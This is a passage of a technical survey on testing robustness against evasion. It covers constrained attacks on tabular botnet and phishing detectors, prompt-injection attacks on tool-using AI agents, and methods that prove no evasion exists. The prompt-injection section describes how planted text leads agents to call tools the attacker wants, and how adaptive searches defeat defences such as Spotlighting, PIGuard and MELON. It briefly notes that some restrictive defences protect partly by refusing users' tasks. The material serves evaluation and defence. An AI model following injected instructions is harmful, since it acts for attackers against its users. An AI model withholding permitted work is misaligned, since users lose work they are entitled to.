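| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

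For TabNet, VIME and RLN, practically every record has an evasion that satisfies the written rules. CAPGD gave valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they were far too high. MOEVA's bounds were also far too high at first. After 100 iterations of MOEVA, RLN looked almost as robust as TabTransformer, but after 1,000 its measured robustness had fallen to zero.

TabTransformer's drop of 0.2 points corresponds to about one record, since the test set contains roughly 400 botnet records. At least one reachable evasion therefore exists, but the search does not show whether the other records could also evade detection. The search found no evasions for STG, though some may still exist.

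Widening the distance limit hardly mattered for most models. With 100 iterations, raising ε from 0.5 to 5 left RLN at 94.0% and lowered VIME only from 40.8% to 34.0%. A longer search at ε = 0.5 found evasions for nearly all their records, so the shorter search had missed evasions that existed within that limit. The exception was TabTransformer, which fell to 86.5% at ε = 5, so its 95% holds only for the smaller limit. The researchers varied one budget at a time, and a longer search at ε = 5 might lower the figure further.

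To find out whether the rules were blocking the gradient attack, they ran CAPGD again with only some of the rules in force:

| Rules in force | VIME | TabNet | STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| The 34 limits on packet size | 0.0% | 31.4% | 95.3% |
| A tenth of the 324 ordering rules | 11.3% | 43.0% | 95.3% |
| Half of the ordering rules | 93.2% | 84.5% | 95.3% |
| Either equality on its own | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% |

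These results show that the gradients of VIME and TabNet are good enough to fool both models. The attack fails because of the constraints, and a single equality constraint is enough to stop it. The results don't show that valid evasions exist, because an evasion found under only some of the constraints may break the others.

CAPGD's repair can't fix these equalities because it only handles rules with a single feature on the left, and these have sums on both sides. A tester could rewrite each rule to isolate one feature, or project onto the equality directly, which takes one line of algebra. Chernikova and Oprea's gradient attack, which updates dependent features together, did far better on this kind of botnet data, although with a different network and distance limit. CAPGD's failure is therefore weak evidence that gradients are useless here.

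Even with one equality in force, CAPGD followed by MOEVA evaded the other four models on at least one record but never evaded STG, so the rules don't explain STG's result. For each feature, STG learns a gate that can switch the feature off. A tester with white-box access can read the gates to check whether they have switched off all 432 features that the attacker can change. If they have, no evasion exists. If some gates are open, an evasion may still exist.

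RLN's collapse also suggests that a defence tested only against a short search may look stronger than it is. Adversarial training raised VIME's accuracy from 40.8% to 94.0% against a search of only 100 iterations, but RLN also had 94.0% accuracy after 100 iterations, without any defence.

### The phishing data

The phishing dataset has 63 features and 14 rules. Half the rules are simple comparisons, such as that a hostname cannot be longer than the full web address, and half are if-then rules. CAPGD did much better on this dataset. The table also includes the combined attack, CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD failed. Each cell gives robust accuracy and running time.

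| Model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9%, 1 s | 18.2%, 75 s | 8.9%, 17 s |
| RLN | 94.4% | 12.6%, 1 s | 23.6%, 74 s | 10.8%, 19 s |
| VIME | 92.5% | 56.3%, 2 s | 56.5%, 70 s | 49.5%, 51 s |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3%, 8 s | 17.5%, 165 s | 11.0%, 58 s |
| STG | 93.3% | 72.6%, 2 s | 58.2%, 90 s | 58.0%, 73 s |

CAPGD beat MOEVA on two models, about matched it on VIME and came close on TabNet, all in a small fraction of the time. MOEVA was clearly better only on STG. But the two attacks succeeded on partly different inputs, so CAA, which combines them, did better than either alone. In a comparison across all four datasets that also included a third attack, 477 inputs were evaded only by CAPGD and 953 only by MOEVA.

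The distance limit also mattered much more than on the botnet data. Under CAA, STG's accuracy fell from 58.0% at ε = 0.5 to 16.1% at ε = 1 and zero at ε = 5. A tester therefore can't assume that either the distance limit or the search length will be what limits the attack, and has to vary both.

### Tabular foundation models

Newer models for tables need no training on the task. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers pre-trained on synthetic tables. A user supplies labelled examples, called the context, along with each record to classify. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both with CAPGD and CAA. They also hardened the models by replacing examples in the context with attacked versions, which leaves the weights unchanged. These are the results on the phishing data:

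| Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| TabICL, hardened against CAPGD | 96.4% | 95.8% | 31.0% |
| TabICL, hardened against CAA | 97.3% | 97.0% | 75.6% |

TabICL was slightly less robust than TabPFNv2 under CAA, but a tester who used only the gradient attack, CAPGD, would have rated it far more robust. CAA also still evaded the CAPGD-hardened model on about two thirds of the inputs, but the same tester would have concluded that the hardening nearly solved the problem.

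Hardening against CAA looks much better, but the 75.6% is also only an upper bound, because it comes from a 100-iteration search with the same attack used in the hardening. Increasing the iterations from 50 to 200 more than halved the original models' accuracy on this dataset.

Transfer attacks show that CAA also missed evasions of the original TabICL. Records built to fool RLN, without any access to TabICL, reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%, a larger drop than the direct attack caused.

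Djilani and colleagues left out the botnet data because these models accept at most 500 features. Their results therefore don't cover any of the rules that made CAPGD fail on that data.

### Newer attacks and tools

Some recent methods are designed to keep gradient attacks closer to the rules. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses a diffusion process to pull altered loan records back towards validity. This method fooled the network about as often as CAPGD with much smaller violations, measured as the sum of squared violations of six rules. However, a record with even a small violation is still invalid. For example, a 59-month loan is closer to valid than a 50-month loan, but the lender offers neither.

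Other attacks need no gradients. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) presents one for mixed numerical and categorical data. The attack uses only the model's decisions, so it suits an attacker who cannot see the probabilities that MOEVA relies on.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool with five attacks, four of which need no gradients. After each attack, the tool can round numbers and keep only the largest value in each category, as in the protocol example. Its validity check covers categories but not relations such as the one between packets and total bytes.

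AURORA also gives less weight to records far from the original. A record within a set distance counts as a full success, and one 50% beyond that distance counts as 0.55 of a success. Invalid records can lose weight but never count as zero. This weighting may be useful for comparing attacks, but it doesn't measure whether evasions exist. To measure that, a valid record within the attacker's limits should count as one, however far it is from the original, and an invalid record should count as zero.

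The tool's worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each type of goal. This can still overstate robustness, because different attacks succeed on different inputs. On the phishing data, the stronger attack alone left TabNet with 17.5% accuracy, while running both attacks left it with 11.0%.

### Which attack to run first

If every attack will get its full budget, the order affects the running time but not which inputs the attacks can evade, apart from random variation. Let attack G cost c_G per input and succeed on a share p_G of inputs, and let attack S cost c_S and succeed on p_S. The second attack runs only where the first failed, so the expected cost per input is

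c_G + (1 − p_G) c_S if G goes first, and c_S + (1 − p_S) c_G if S goes first.

The first is smaller when

p_G / c_G > p_S / c_S.

The tester should therefore start with the attack that has the highest success rate per second of runtime. For TabTransformer on the phishing data, CAPGD succeeded on 88% of correctly classified records in about 1 second, and MOEVA succeeded on 81% in 75 seconds. CAPGD should run first because its success rate per second is more than 80 times MOEVA's.

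Running G before S takes less time than running S alone if p_G is greater than c_G / c_S. If G takes 1/75 as long as S, running it first saves time when it succeeds on more than one input in 75. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, so its running time was wasted, but CAA took only 9 to 25 seconds longer than MOEVA, which took between 98 and 157 seconds. A trial on a few dozen inputs before the full run gives a rough estimate of the success rates and running times.

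With three or more attacks, the tester should re-estimate the success rates on the inputs that remain, since those are harder. A graph-search attack called BF* reduced TabNet's accuracy on the botnet data from 96.1% to 13.0%, but running MOEVA first leaves no inputs for it to attack. Across all the datasets, BF* found evasions for only five inputs that CAPGD and MOEVA had both missed, and it once took almost three hours where MOEVA took 77 seconds. Finding those five inputs may justify the time if the tester wants to claim that a model is robust, but probably not if the goal is to compare two models.

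The last attack in the sequence needs the largest budget, because the reported accuracy depends on the inputs on which it fails. Doubling the budget once is a poor test of whether the search has finished. On the botnet data, going from 50 to 100 iterations lowered RLN's accuracy by less than two points, but going from 100 to 200 lowered it by 70 points.

Running CAPGD first, and then MOEVA only on the inputs where CAPGD fails, is meant to find as many evasions as possible with a given amount of computing. It gives a biased estimate of how much searching an attacker without gradients would have to do, because MOEVA skips the inputs that CAPGD already solved. To measure this accurately, the tester has to run MOEVA on every input.

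## Testing defences of language models against injected instructions

When a language model reads email or web pages for its user, an attacker can plant an instruction in them and hope the model will follow it. This is called prompt injection. The most worrying targets are agents, models that can use tools, for example to send messages or pay bills. The attacker has far more freedom than in the botnet tests, since almost any string of characters is a valid email. But they can write only in certain places, often without knowing what the user will ask.

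### An attacker who can write only in certain places

Let s be the developer's instructions, u the user's request and d the material the agent fetches, with a slot that an outsider can fill. If the attacker fills it with text t, the agent reads s, u and d[t]. The feasible set is

S = { (s, u, d[t]) : t is a text the attacker could put in the slot }.

A reachable evasion exists if some member of S makes the agent take a specified wrong action, such as forwarding a file to the attacker. In the threat model of *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the attacker cannot change s, u, the model's weights or the software that runs the agent, but knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. Jailbreaks are a different problem because the user is the attacker.

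Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. It pairs ordinary user requests with attacker goals and marks places where an outsider's text would naturally appear. When the agent stops, a program checks the result, such as whether an email was sent.

Before the search begins, evaluators must also settle other points, including what the attacker knows and can observe. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor the defence. This attacker plants one text, perhaps in a hotel review, that agents will read while serving different users. The attacker sees only the successes, just as a thief sees only the payments that arrive. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the attacker the exact request and a transcript of every attempt. The paper calls this deliberately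 permissive, because real attackers rarely know so much and risk getting caught each time they fail. The table compares the choices in *AutoDojo* with those for a gradient attack that Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran on AgentDojo in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

| To settle in advance | Ma and colleagues | Hofer and colleagues, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
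| Where the attacker can write | Items the agent reads, such as a review or a transaction record | AgentDojo's slots in emails, files and web pages |
| How much | The injected passage; the text around it stays the same | 30 tokens around a fixed instruction |
| Knowledge of the user's request | None | The exact request, or only a sample of typical ones |
| What the attacker sees in return | The number of successes | The model's gradients |
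| Attempts | Six rounds of revision | Four runs of 800 steps |
| Success | The agent completes the attacker's task | The same |

As with randomised image defences, the number of attempts matters, because an injection may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Against GPT-5, Hofer and colleagues' best attack succeeded in 4.7% of runs. Over four independent attempts, it succeeded at least once in 30% of the test cases.

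Using another language model to judge whether attacks succeeded can distort the result. Hofer and colleagues compared such a judge, which saw only the agent's first response, with AgentDojo's programs. The judge identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful on a small open model had worked, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. Relying on its verdicts would have overstated the success rate about twofold on the small model and more than threefold on GPT-5.

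### Why gradients are weak guides over text

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot submit a point between them. GCG, the standard gradient attack, therefore uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each swap. If v is the current token's list of numbers and w the replacement's, the estimate is

change in loss ≈ ∇L(v) · (w − v).

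The formula extends the slope at the current token in a straight line to the new one. *GlitchMiner* (2024) points out that this estimate is most accurate close to its starting point, and the replacement may be far away. Suppose each token is a single number, the loss is L(v) = (v − 1)², and the current token is at 0, where the slope is −2. For a token at 1, the estimated change is −2 and the true change is −1. For a token at 4, the estimated change is −8 but the loss rises by 8, so the estimate ranks the worse swap first. This is why GCG tries a large batch of promising swaps before choosing one.

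Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good this ranking is. They were looking for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of the model Gemma 2 2B rather than attacking the model, but GCG works the same way for both purposes. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the most favourable gradients, those that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranking. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, so the gradient carries some information.

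In attacks on agents, GCG's gradient may lose even its small advantage over random token choices. Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient with random choices and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. They also tested TAP, in which a language model rewrites the injection after seeing how the agent responded. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and took 2.4 hours per run, compared with 24.1% and 21.9 hours for GCG. Texts that GCG had optimised on open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time.

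With image models, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking. Qwen3-4B had no added defence, so here the same pattern is evidence of a weak white-box attack. The test with an unlimited budget is also less useful for language models, because even unconstrained attacks on them can fail without considerable manual effort, according to Schwinn and colleagues. AgentDojo offers a partial substitute by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot carry out the task even then, a failed injection is not evidence of robustness.

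### Twelve defences under adaptive search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, ten against injections and two against jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the kinds of search they thought most likely to work:

- Gradient search, which they used against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks from the scores of earlier ones. They used it against four.
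- Evolutionary search, in which a language model revises a pool of earlier attempts. They used it against the eight defences they tested on AgentDojo.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom competed for $20,000 in prizes on AgentDojo tasks.

The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

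Those headline figures do not hold for every model. The table gives attack success rates for two of the four models, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
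| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so its failure when a defence is added is no evidence that the defence helps. On the same model, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Spotlighting may give partial protection, or the search may have missed evasions, since it ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

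The search also succeeded more often when it had details of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with the paper and implementation.

Both people and the evolutionary search attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each of these, while the search succeeded on 69%, so the search missed some attacks that work. This result is weaker evidence that people are better attackers, because it compares the combined successes of many participants with one run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

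A search can also miss evasions by returning to whatever worked before. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one family of techniques. The unrestricted attacker could have used that family too, so the 60% was a loose upper bound on the model's robustness. They therefore report coverage, the share of known techniques that work at least once, alongside the success rate. Their own attack reached over 90% coverage against one open model, while no other attack they ran exceeded 65%.

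### The objection that the attacker is too strong

Some designers of defences decline to make claims about adaptive attackers. *RAISED* (2026) limits its claims to injections written independently of the defended model, and argues that repeated querying is an extra capability that should be studied as a separate question. The paper does report an adaptive attack, but the attack's reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper acknowledges that such a failure is not evidence of robustness. Its narrower claim is legitimate but covers few real situations, because anyone can copy a working injection that someone else found through repeated queries.

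A more practical objection is that adaptive tests take a lot of resources. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, reports that this limited how many training settings it could compare. Ma and colleagues object that the attacks of Nasr and colleagues are hard to reproduce or scale up because people often helped to generate them. They also describe the attacker in those tests as having white-box access, although only one of the twelve tests used gradients.

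Their own attack used far fewer resources but still overturned some claims. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed injection, but six rounds of revision raised the attack's success rate to 28%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time. With more feedback and more attempts, Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time on the related Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When comparing defences, attacking each one with equal effort matters more than attacking with enormous effort. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) ran 18 attack searches against every version of the prompt it compared. It then tested the best attack from each search on 60 new items, which reduces the chance that a lucky result decides the comparison.

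### Simpler objectives

A test of whether a model produces harmful output has to define harm, and people disagree about where it begins. Schwinn and colleagues propose that researchers also study narrower problems whose objectives a program can measure, such as getting a model to reveal a key it was trained to withhold unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Because the trigger guarantees that a successful input exists, a failed attack means the search missed it. An unlimited budget provides a similar check for attacks on images.

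*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tests injections with a similarly clear objective. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent call a random, usually harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. For example, an agent booking a tutoring session might record someone's vital signs instead. Choosing the right tool scores 0.4, and the tool's arguments share the other 0.6. If the tool has two arguments and the agent gets one right but gives the wrong number for the other, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.03 = 0.73, with the 0.03 awarded for naming the second argument correctly. An attack succeeds only if it scores above 0.99, but partial scores give the search a measure of progress.

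Using injected instructions with harmless goals lets a test measure resistance to injection separately from refusal of dangerous requests. If the goal is dangerous, a model that would otherwise follow injected instructions may refuse because the request looks dangerous, and the test would count that refusal as resistance to injection. However, the success rate of injections with harmless goals does not show how often the model would do real damage.

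Older tests seem to have become too easy. By mid-2025, fixed injections no longer worked on leading models. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public human competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues then used language-model agents that share notes while they search, and found working injections even against the most robust models they tested. Every target was markedly less resistant to stronger attacking models. The researchers had switched off Gemini's usual surrounding protections, so their Gemini results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

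Schwinn and colleagues themselves give the main argument against simplification, which is that real attackers face filters, monitoring and other components that a simplified test leaves out. People have also found weaknesses that automatic attacks missed, such as a model answering a forbidden question when it is rephrased in the past tense. A simple objective is therefore most useful for comparing searches or models, while claims about a product require testing the whole product.

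### Limits on unnatural text

Gradient attacks tend to produce gibberish, which a filter can catch. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore proposed a limit on how unnatural an attack's text may be. They studied jailbreaks, but a tester could apply the same limit to injections.

They counted how often each token follows another in a large body of ordinary text, which gives a probability P for every pair. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

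(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

A text is allowed if the perplexity of every window is below 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. If six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a hundred and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is (10¹² × 10⁹)^(1/7) = 1,000. The window therefore passes despite containing one very unlikely pair, though a run of such pairs would exceed the threshold.

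A filter based on word-pair counts stopped the strongest attacks in their original form. After Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to choose only swaps the filter permitted, a random-search attack succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. The researchers preferred word-pair counts to a language model's own perplexity partly because using perplexity would make each attempt require a lot of computation, and that difficulty could be mistaken for robustness.

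As with plausibility in malware, the limit belongs in the threat model only if a filter or a person enforces it. It also does little against injections that language models write, because those are already fluent. Ma and colleagues found that an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction when the user leaves the agent to decide which actions to take, for example by telling it to do everything on an online to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini, their attack got past PIGuard on 54.2% of such tasks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything.

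### Restricting what the agent can do

Other defences limit what the agent can do even if an injection fools the model. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. Progent permits only certain tool calls. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that with such a design, the model has to resist injections only in narrow, well-defined sub-tasks.

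Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. If a policy fixed in advance forbids the attacker's action and the software enforces that policy correctly, no injected text can cause the action. Testing another thousand attacks on the model would then add almost no information. But if the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the policy has to allow a payment, and whoever writes the bill may be able to choose the recipient.

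The overall attack success rate depends on the proportion of test tasks on which the policy rules out the attack. If the policy rules it out on 80% of tasks and the attack works on 30% of the others, the overall rate is 6%. If the policy rules it out on only 20% of tasks, the rate rises to 24%, although the defence is the same. Nasr and colleagues therefore suggest testing these designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

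Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attack against four restrictive defences. Against three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 11% regardless of how open-ended the user's request was. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models it also reduced completed user tasks the most. With no attack, DRIFT lowered the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Some of the protection comes from refusing work, since Progent and DRIFT allow only read-only tools on many open-ended requests. This stops the attacker but may also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

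These designs may still contain a language model that an attacker can fool. DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the fixed attack, but at most 9.0% of the time. Progent can use a language model to write its policy, and LaunchSafe Research aimed its adaptive attack at that component in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Progent's designers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own attacks on it. A search that targets only the main model would miss attacks on these other models.

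*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent. It tested each on five models with 200 cases per model, and nine of the ten results overlapped with the undefended ones. With 200 cases, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations, which controlled commands but did not reproduce the full systems. The results are still a warning to anyone who deploys a simplified version, because the protection depends on exactly which actions the software checks.

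A defence can also restrict what the model says. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine set-ups for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't leak was a filter in ordinary application code that checks each response before the user sees it, which was tested with 15,000 attacks. Those attacks all came from one adaptive attacker, so a different attacker might still find a leak. To rule that out, a tester would have to analyse which responses the filter lets through, which is far more practical for a short program than for a language model.

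## Proving that no evasion exists

Attacks can show that an evasion exists, V(x) = 1, but a failed attack leaves V(x) unknown. To show that V(x) = 0, a tester needs an argument that covers every member of S(x). Each input therefore gets one of three verdicts:

- Evasion found: the tester has a valid input that the detector passes.
- Absence proved: the detector provably flags every input the specified attacker could submit.
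- Undecided: the attacks failed, and the tester has no proof either.

In the first section's example, attacks got 30 of 95 detected files past the detector, so true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 65%. If a proof rules out evasion for 50 of the other 65 files, 15 remain undecided, and the true figure lies between 50% and 65%.

### When there is nothing to find

Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, a method for training detectors on new malware families, explains why no generator of evasive malware can guarantee a success. For a malware sample m, let S(m) be all the variants that keep its malicious behaviour. The evasions are

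E(m) = { m′ in S(m) : f(m′) = benign }.

If the detector flags every member of S(m), E(m) is empty and every attack fails, however long it runs. Rullo adds that even when evasions exist, no single budget is large enough for every sample, detector and attack.

The argument shows that E(m) can be empty, not that it is empty for any product on the market. The point about budgets has an exception when S(m) is small enough for an attack to try every member. If none passes, the failed attack proves that E(m) is empty.

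### Searching every permitted input

The add-only attacker on the toy Android detector had only four permitted apps, so checking all four proved that no evasion existed. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) organises larger searches of this kind as a graph. Each point is a permitted version of the input, and each arrow is an edit, weighted by the resources it requires.

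Uniform-cost search always checks the cheapest unchecked version next, so the first evasion it finds is the cheapest one. If the tester stops the search after it has checked every version costing up to $75 without finding an evasion, this proves that no evasion costs $75 or less. If the search checks every possible version without finding one, no evasion exists at any price.

The number of versions grows very quickly with the number of features. Kulynych and colleagues tested a Twitter bot detector that used 11 numerical features, each divided into 20 ranges, and a record of which of six apps the account had used. These features allow up to about 10¹⁶ combinations. Checking them all for one account would take five months at a billion per second.

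A*, a standard search algorithm, avoids much of this work by calculating a lower bound on each version's remaining cost. If the score must fall by 6 and no edit lowers it by more than 2, an evasion is at least three edits away. The search first explores versions with the lowest sum of cost so far and this bound. It still finds the lowest-cost evasion if the bound never exceeds the true remaining cost.

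On 41 bot accounts, A* checked up to 32 times fewer versions than uniform-cost search. It took an average of 2.2 changes to make the detector classify a bot as human, the fewest possible with the allowed edits. Multiplying A*'s lower bound on the remaining changes by five made the search about 1,000 times faster. This weakens the guarantee, because the evasion found may use up to five times as many changes as necessary, but in this test every evasion still used the fewest possible.

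The minimum remaining cost was easy to calculate because the detector was linear, but this can take a lot of computation for other models. Kulynych and colleagues also tried a quick approximation on a non-linear model. It led to the lowest-cost evasion every time, but it can overestimate the remaining cost, so it doesn't guarantee that result.

### Encoding a tree ensemble for a solver

Many malware detectors add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) translates such a detector into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

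A toy Windows detector with two trees uses the number of functions a file imports and whether the file has a valid signature. It flags the file if the trees' outputs add up to more than 0.

- Tree 1 gives −2 for fewer than 10 imports and +2 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +3 for fewer than 20 imports. Otherwise it gives −3 if the file is signed and −1 if it is not.

The encoding has one yes-or-no variable for each question. Let p₁ be 1 if there are fewer than 10 imports, p₂ be 1 if there are fewer than 20, and p₃ be 1 if the file is signed. It also has a variable for each possible output, which is 1 if the tree gives that output and 0 if not: a₁ and a₂ for tree 1, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ for tree 2. The rules are:

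- Answers must agree: p₁ ≤ p₂, since a number below 10 is also below 20.
- Each tree gives one output: a₁ + a₂ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1.
- Outputs must match the answers: a₁ = p₁, b₁ = p₂, b₂ ≤ p₃ and b₃ ≤ 1 − p₃.
- The file must pass: −2a₁ + 2a₂ + 3b₁ − 3b₂ − b₃ ≤ 0.

Suppose the malware is unsigned and the attacker cannot get a signature. This adds the rule p₃ = 0, which makes b₂ zero and b₃ equal to 1 − p₂. The total score becomes

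−2p₁ + 2(1 − p₁) + 3p₂ − (1 − p₂) = 1 + 4(p₂ − p₁).

Since p₁ ≤ p₂, the score is at least 1, so the detector flags the file whatever the number of imports. Changing the rules changes the result:

| Rules | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, no signature available | 1 | Absence proved |
| All rules, signature available | −1, with 20 or more imports and a signature | Evasion found |
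| No signature available, p₁ ≤ p₂ left out | −3, with fewer than 10 imports and at least 20 | False alarm |

The solver can also find the smallest evasion by minimising the size of the change. For a large ensemble, it splits the problem into two branches, one with a variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. It discards a branch when the remaining rules have no solution even if the variables can take fractional values.

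Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble can produce a given label is NP-complete, so the solver may need exponential time in the worst case. It still found the smallest evasions of a 1,000-tree ensemble that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. When they hardened the ensemble by training it on attacked images, the solver was still running after a day. A faster approximate search had already found evasions of the hardened model, but it remained unknown whether smaller ones existed. The hardened trees were also deeper, with room for four times as many outputs, which may explain part of the difficulty.

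### Putting the attacker's limits into a proof

In a graph search, the tester enforces a limit by leaving out forbidden edits. In a mixed-integer program, the tester adds it as a constraint, such as p₃ = 0. Some limits are hard to express this way, such as the traffic rule "total bytes = packets × mean size", which isn't linear because it multiplies two unknowns. A tester can replace it with "total bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets". All real traffic in that example satisfies this looser rule, but so do some impossible records.

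A tester can safely replace the rule with a looser one because a proof over the larger set also covers everything the real attacker can submit. For the same reason, the tester can drop a requirement that no solver can check, such as "the program must still run", without invalidating the proof. A stricter rule is unsafe because a proof over a smaller set can miss an evasion.

But a looser set makes the proof harder to obtain, because the solver may return a candidate evasion that nobody could build. The input remains undecided until the tester either builds the candidate or adds a correct rule that excludes it and reruns the solver. Loose sets can also greatly understate the attacker's cost. Kulynych and colleagues compared their exact costs with a standard measure that lets features take any value. The true minimum was up to 26 times higher, and up to 486 times higher when the attacker wanted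 the detector to be at least 75% confident that the bot was human.

Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard too. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that verifiers either approximate the bounds on a network's output or do a complete search, which takes much more computation.

The proof must also apply to the deployed software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on networks built to behave differently at different numerical precisions. One network scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, and the verifiers did not cover every environment where such networks might run. The result matters most to someone who gets a network from an untrusted supplier, who could plant such behaviour deliberately.

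### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A detector is monotone if raising a feature never lowers its malware score. Suppose the detector flags every file that scores above a fixed threshold, and the attacker can only raise features. Let z be a file that the detector flags and z′ the attacker's version. Then z′ scores at least as high as z, so the detector flags it too.

1. The attacker can only raise features, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) for every feature.
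2. The detector is monotone, so g(φ(z)) ≤ g(φ(z′)).
3. The score of z was high enough for the detector to flag it, so the score of z′ is too.

The proof needs no search and holds for any number of additions, whatever the attacker knows. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states it for Windows malware and also proves a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone function of suitably processed features.

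A monotone detector is less accurate because it cannot treat any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. An ordinary neural network reached 89.9% and a monotone one 69.0%.

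Eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples failed against both the ordinary and the monotone network, so both had a measured robustness of 100%. Evasions may still exist for the ordinary network, but monotonicity proves that none exist for the other network if the attacker cannot lower the 40 features.

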